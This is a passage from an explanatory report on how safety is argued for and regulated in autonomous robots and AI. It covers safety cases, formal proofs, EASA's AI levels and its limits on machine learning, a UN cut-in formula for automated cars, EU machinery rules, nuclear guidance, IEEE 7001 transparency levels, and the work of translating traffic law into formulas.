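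The evidence for the warehouse robot is even more mixed. Suppose there is a proof about its controller, its camera was accurate in 99.9% of frames, and a surveyor is 95% sure that the map shows every fixed obstacle. The product of the two figures, about 0.949, is not the probability that a journey is safe, because the first is a frequency and the second is a degree of belief about a single fact. The surveyor's 5% doubt is about whether the map omits an obstacle. If it does, every journey past that obstacle is dangerous, so the doubt doesn't mean that 50 journeys in 1,000 are dangerous. The proof has no percentage, and any doubt about it concerns its assumptions and whether the model matches the robot.

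A safety case is an attempt to combine the results in an argument instead of a single number. The argument is structured and supported by evidence, and it concludes that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Part of a safety case for the warehouse robot might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The controller stays near its path, even through three bad frames in a row | Proof | Whether the wheels and brakes match the model |
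| The camera never gives more than three bad frames in a row | Test drives in different light | Whether the tests included the worst conditions |
| The map shows every fixed obstacle | The surveyor's judgement | Whether somebody has since moved a shelf |

Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams. The team behind the pipe-following underwater vehicle used Goal Structuring Notation, which connects each goal to the smaller goals and evidence that support it. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), the inspection rover's developers first analysed hazards with a safety-case tool called AdvoCATE, then derived 28 requirements, which they formalised and verified. A reader can therefore trace each proof back to the hazard it is meant to control.

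Working down from hazards can also produce a more useful claim than working up from the components' guarantees. The rover's developers started with the requirement that it must never run out of battery and verified that the components' contracts imply this. Luckcuck and colleagues applied their own rules to the same rover, working upwards from the components, and could show only that it recharges fully when required. This claim is weaker because a rover could satisfy it and still run out of battery on the way to the charger. However, working upwards may reveal behaviour nobody thought to ask about.

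People must still judge whether the evidence in a safety case is sufficient. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, and say that it usually involves external review. A reviewer can question every link in the argument, but a diagram of it shows only the hazards that someone listed.

Developers also have to update the argument when the robot changes. As with FEARL's large model, if they retrain the warehouse robot's camera network, they have to repeat the test drives but can keep the proof, provided the new network meets the same limits. If they also double the robot's speed, they need a new proof, because the robot travels twice as far during every bad frame.

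## What do regulators require at different levels of autonomy?

In aviation, road transport and nuclear power, a regulator usually decides whether the evidence for a robot's safety is good enough. Regulators could demand more evidence when a machine has less supervision, when its failure would do more harm, or when its software is harder to analyse. In practice, they usually give the most weight to the severity of harm. The level of autonomy mainly affects who must respond when something goes wrong, and the kind of AI matters most when a system learns.

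| Sector | Effect of the level of autonomy | Effect of the severity of harm | Effect of the kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EU) | Higher levels add requirements | Sets how rigorous the evidence must be | Machine learning may not yet perform the most critical functions |
| Road vehicles (UN, UK) | Determines whether a person must be ready to take over | The manufacturer must analyse it | Little or none |
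| Machinery (EU) | Adds rules on supervision | Safety functions get the strictest checks | Self-evolving safety functions need an outside assessment |
| Nuclear (UK, US, Canada) | Considered together with harm | Considered together with autonomy | Guidance, but no separate set of rules |

### Aviation: authority and harm

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how much authority it has. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes levels 1 to 3, and a paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific adds a level 0.

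| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | A person decides and acts, with help from the AI |
| 2 | The AI can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The AI has full authority, and no person is involved |

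Aviation also has an older scale, the development assurance levels, which rates software by the harm its failure could cause. It runs from A, for catastrophic effects, to D, for minor effects, and E, for none. In the concept paper, EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of this scale. For example, a program that highlights the runway for a pilot landing in fog is only level 1, because the pilot flies the aircraft, but highlighting the wrong strip of ground could kill everyone on board. A program that adjusts the cabin lights could do hardly any harm, yet it would be level 3B if it worked without supervision.

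EASA uses both the AI level and the assurance level to select the objectives a developer must meet. Some objectives apply only from a certain AI level upwards, and at the higher assurance levels, people independent of the developers must check that some objectives have been met. EASA expects level 3 to bring more objectives. Less supervision therefore means more work for the developer, but a level 1 system with a critical function can still need very rigorous evidence.

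EASA's limits also depend on the kind of AI. It will initially reject any machine-learning component that needs assurance level A or B, although conventional software can qualify for level A. If the component learned from unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D.

One reason for the difference is that the usual software tests don't work on neural networks. For critical conventional code, developers must show that their tests have exercised every part of the program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

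EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" as far as needed. It suggests monitoring the AI component's output and switching to a traditional backup system when necessary, much like the Simplex architecture. The backup can make up for gaps in explaining the network or checking its training, but it can't replace the safety assessment of the whole system.

The concept paper also reports that some applicants are returning to symbolic AI because of aviation's high safety standards. This is some evidence that inspectable designs have a practical advantage with a regulator, though they aren't approved automatically. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue of the concept paper that adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and level 3 systems to its guidance (EASA, 2026).

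### Draft rules and a ban on learning in flight

None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, roughly levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until then, developers agree special conditions with EASA for each project.

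The draft rules do not allow AI models to keep learning during operations. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that this "is not permitted in certified environments". Developers may retrain a model on the ground and then introduce the new version through a documented change process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and will start with learned AI. The distinction matters for formal analysis because a proof about one set of weights need not hold once the weights change.

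The industry's own draft standard has the same limit. Engineers from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing it together since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), state that the first issue will cover only supervised learning that takes place before deployment, up to assurance level C. The committee received about 1,800 comments in one ballot and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

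Robots often learn by trial and error, so this standard will exclude many of them even if their networks stop learning before delivery.

### Proof as an optional kind of evidence

Developers can already use formal methods to meet the objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, explains how. EASA recognises the supplement in *AMC 20-115D*, its guidance on airborne software. According to NASA's *DO 330 case studies*, developers can now get certification credit for formal methods without having to justify them as an alternative to the normal methods.

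Instead of testing many inputs, a developer might prove that a program never divides by zero. DO-333 requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The developer also has to justify the assumptions behind the proof.

DO-333 is optional, and a developer can reach even assurance level A through testing and review. A level 3B system would not automatically need a proof either. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* says developers were likely to need more guidance than the supplement provides, and NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples.

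Proof tools also need scrutiny, since neural-network verifiers have given wrong answers. A NASA project simulated the qualification of a model checker, Kind 2, to find out what a regulator would need. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that a tool may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A verifier that writes out its proofs for a small, trusted checker could meet this condition.

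DO-333 was written for ordinary software, but EASA has also looked at using formal methods for neural networks. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* investigated these methods as part of the evidence for machine learning. EASA says the project identified them as an efficient way to meet some of its objectives. EASA's follow-up research includes a test case based on a drone version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system with networks small enough for current verifiers to handle. Such proofs could strengthen an application, but they would not lift the ban on levels A and B.

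### Road vehicles: tests, audits and a careful driver

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways at SAE level 3. Because the car and driver divide the work, the car must ask the driver to take over when it can't continue, and it must stop if the driver doesn't respond. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after asking before it begins to stop.

The regulation also contains a formula for what the car must do when another vehicle cuts in. If the other vehicle is slower by v metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

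v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before full braking. If the difference in speed is 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula therefore requires the car to avoid a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but not one that cuts in 10 metres ahead. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

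An engineer could use this as a formal specification, much like the stopping distances for ground robots. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and test the car on tracks and roads, but the regulation doesn't require a proof.

Formulas of this kind suit a narrow task. For automated driving in general, the UN rules that a working party endorsed in January 2026 rely more on a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The manufacturer has to present this case and show that it manages safety properly. Authorities assess the case, check it with tests and expect the manufacturer to monitor vehicles in use.

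The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act distinguishes between cars with a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, and cars without one, which need a licensed operator. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The UN and the UK both allow a manufacturer to use explicit rules, a neural network or a combination. The level of autonomy affects who is responsible and what the car must do after a fault, but regulators rely mostly on the safety case and tests to judge whether the car is safe.

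### Machinery: when a safety function can change itself

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers can often assess their own machines. But an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour".

If a robot arm learns to pack boxes faster, and a conventional scanner stops it when somebody comes close, the learned packing software doesn't trigger the outside assessment because it has no safety function. Replacing the scanner's software with a network that learns to recognise people does trigger the assessment, even though the arm's level of autonomy stays the same.

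The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stopped learning before sale. A strict reading would cover only systems that continue to change, while a broader one would cover any safety function that engineers trained rather than programmed, including many whose behaviour is just as hard to inspect.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also be designed not to act outside their defined task and movement space, which is close to the logical barrier that Luckcuck recommends. Somebody must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure this data is kept for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a form its operators can understand. A BDI agent could do this by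 reporting its current plan and the beliefs that led to it.

### Nuclear: keeping the safety system separate

Nuclear regulators in the UK, the US and Canada published joint advice on AI in 2024. They ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A program that suggests which pipes to inspect first would need much less evidence than one that operates a safety valve by itself. Developers still have to meet the existing nuclear safety requirements, because the advice doesn't create separate rules for AI.

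The usual way to satisfy such requirements is to make safety independent of the complicated part of the system. *Safe-ROS* describes an inspection robot whose safety system is physically separate from its controller. The controller plans routes and carries out the inspection, while the safety system, a small BDI agent, stops the robot if it gets too close to an obstacle. The researchers verified the agent and its connection to the robot, then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

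This arrangement lets a regulator concentrate on the agent instead of the whole controller. However, the researchers covered only one safety requirement. Stopping prevents a collision, but a robot that stops in a highly radioactive room may be difficult to recover, so a full safety case would also need to address that hazard.

### Grading transparency

Regulators who want inspectable machines need a way to specify how inspectable a machine should be. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021, is meant to provide one. It has separate scales from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. The scale for users is roughly as follows.

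| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A description of how the system works, with examples of what it will do |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | On request, an explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

The separate scales are useful because different people need different information. A hospital might require level 3 for nurses, so that they can ask a delivery robot why it has stopped, and a high level for accident investigators, who need detailed records. EASA similarly distinguishes explanations for pilots from those for engineers and investigators.

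The levels measure what kind of explanation a person can get, which is easier to check than whether the explanation is true. The standard defines transparent information as honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, but a regulator still has to establish that a robot's explanations meet this definition. An engineer can check a BDI agent's explanation against its stored beliefs, but a large robot model might reach level 3 or 4 with fluent answers that don't reflect how it chose its movements. A high level is therefore good evidence of inspectability only if somebody has also checked that the explanations reflect how the robot made its decisions.

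### From a driving licence to a formula

If a regulator does want proof, somebody has to translate the law into a formal specification. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not possible to turn written standards into specifications that verification tools could use. They also found that most standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty. They proposed starting from how pilots and drivers qualify, which helps to find missing requirements but still leaves them in ordinary language.

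The UK's Highway Code shows how much work remains. It tells drivers on fast roads to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. At speed v, that is a distance of 2v, so the obvious formula is □(gap ≥ 2v). At 30 metres per second, the gap must be at least 60 metres.

No car can guarantee this, because another driver may pull into the gap. A better version requires the car to restore the gap within some time T:

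□(gap < 2v → ◇≤T gap ≥ 2v)

The code doesn't give a value for T. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second cuts in 30 metres ahead of the car. If the car slows to 28 metres per second, it needs a gap of 56 metres. The gap grows by 2 metres every second, so reaching that distance takes 13 seconds. If T were 5 seconds, the car would have to slow by at least 4.3 metres per second almost at once, which could surprise the driver behind. A verifier needs a specific value for T, even though an examiner can judge whether a learner dropped back sensibly without one.

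Under the code, drivers should also at least double the gap on wet roads. The formula then needs a definition of "wet" that the car's sensors can apply, which is the same difficulty as defining a pedestrian for a camera.

Laws also differ in the exceptions they allow. An earlier example was a car that may exceed the speed limit only if it believes it cannot otherwise avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations. A car could be proven to satisfy the property in that example and still break German law. The developers would need a different specification for each country, and lawyers to confirm each one.

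EASA's concept paper also mentions the longer-term possibility of licensing an AI agent somewhat as authorities license people. This would reduce the need for formulas, but a licensing exam would have the same limits as other tests.

### Inspectable designs or performance alone?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants rules that favour inspectable designs. It says in Halldale's article that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation, because people must be able to understand and track how a system reaches its decisions. Being able to do this would help investigators after an accident and engineers trying to prevent another.

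For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is no more than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years to log that many hours. If the target were one failure in 100,000 hours, the same fleet could show this in under two weeks. Performance records can therefore support claims about fairly common failures, but for the rarest and worst ones, regulators also need evidence about how the system works or how its developers built it.

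The opposing argument is that regulators should judge a machine by what it does, not by how its software works. Requiring readable software could keep a safer machine off the road, since no list of rules recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network. Readable rules can also be wrong, like those of the smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard focuses on the development process instead of the model that will be used in flight. The agency wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the permitted conditions, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

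Its first trial involved a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how Collins could show that the network complies with existing rules. The precedent is useful but modest, because the function needs only assurance level D, the pilot makes the decision, and one of the three people who describe the project works for Collins.

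EASA may be moving partly in the same direction. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an anonymous summary of EASA's latest draft, reports that a system shown to make flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

The statistical argument seems decisive for the most dangerous functions. The FAA's approach is more convincing for functions whose failures are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to tolerate. A regulator can apply both to one machine by judging a learned component on its performance and requiring proof only for the part that can stop it. The nuclear inspection robot is built this way, as is an aircraft with a conventional backup for its neural network. This doesn't work for a function with no safe fallback, such as recognising the only usable runway in fog. For now, EASA's limit on machine learning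 keeps networks from having sole responsibility for such a task.
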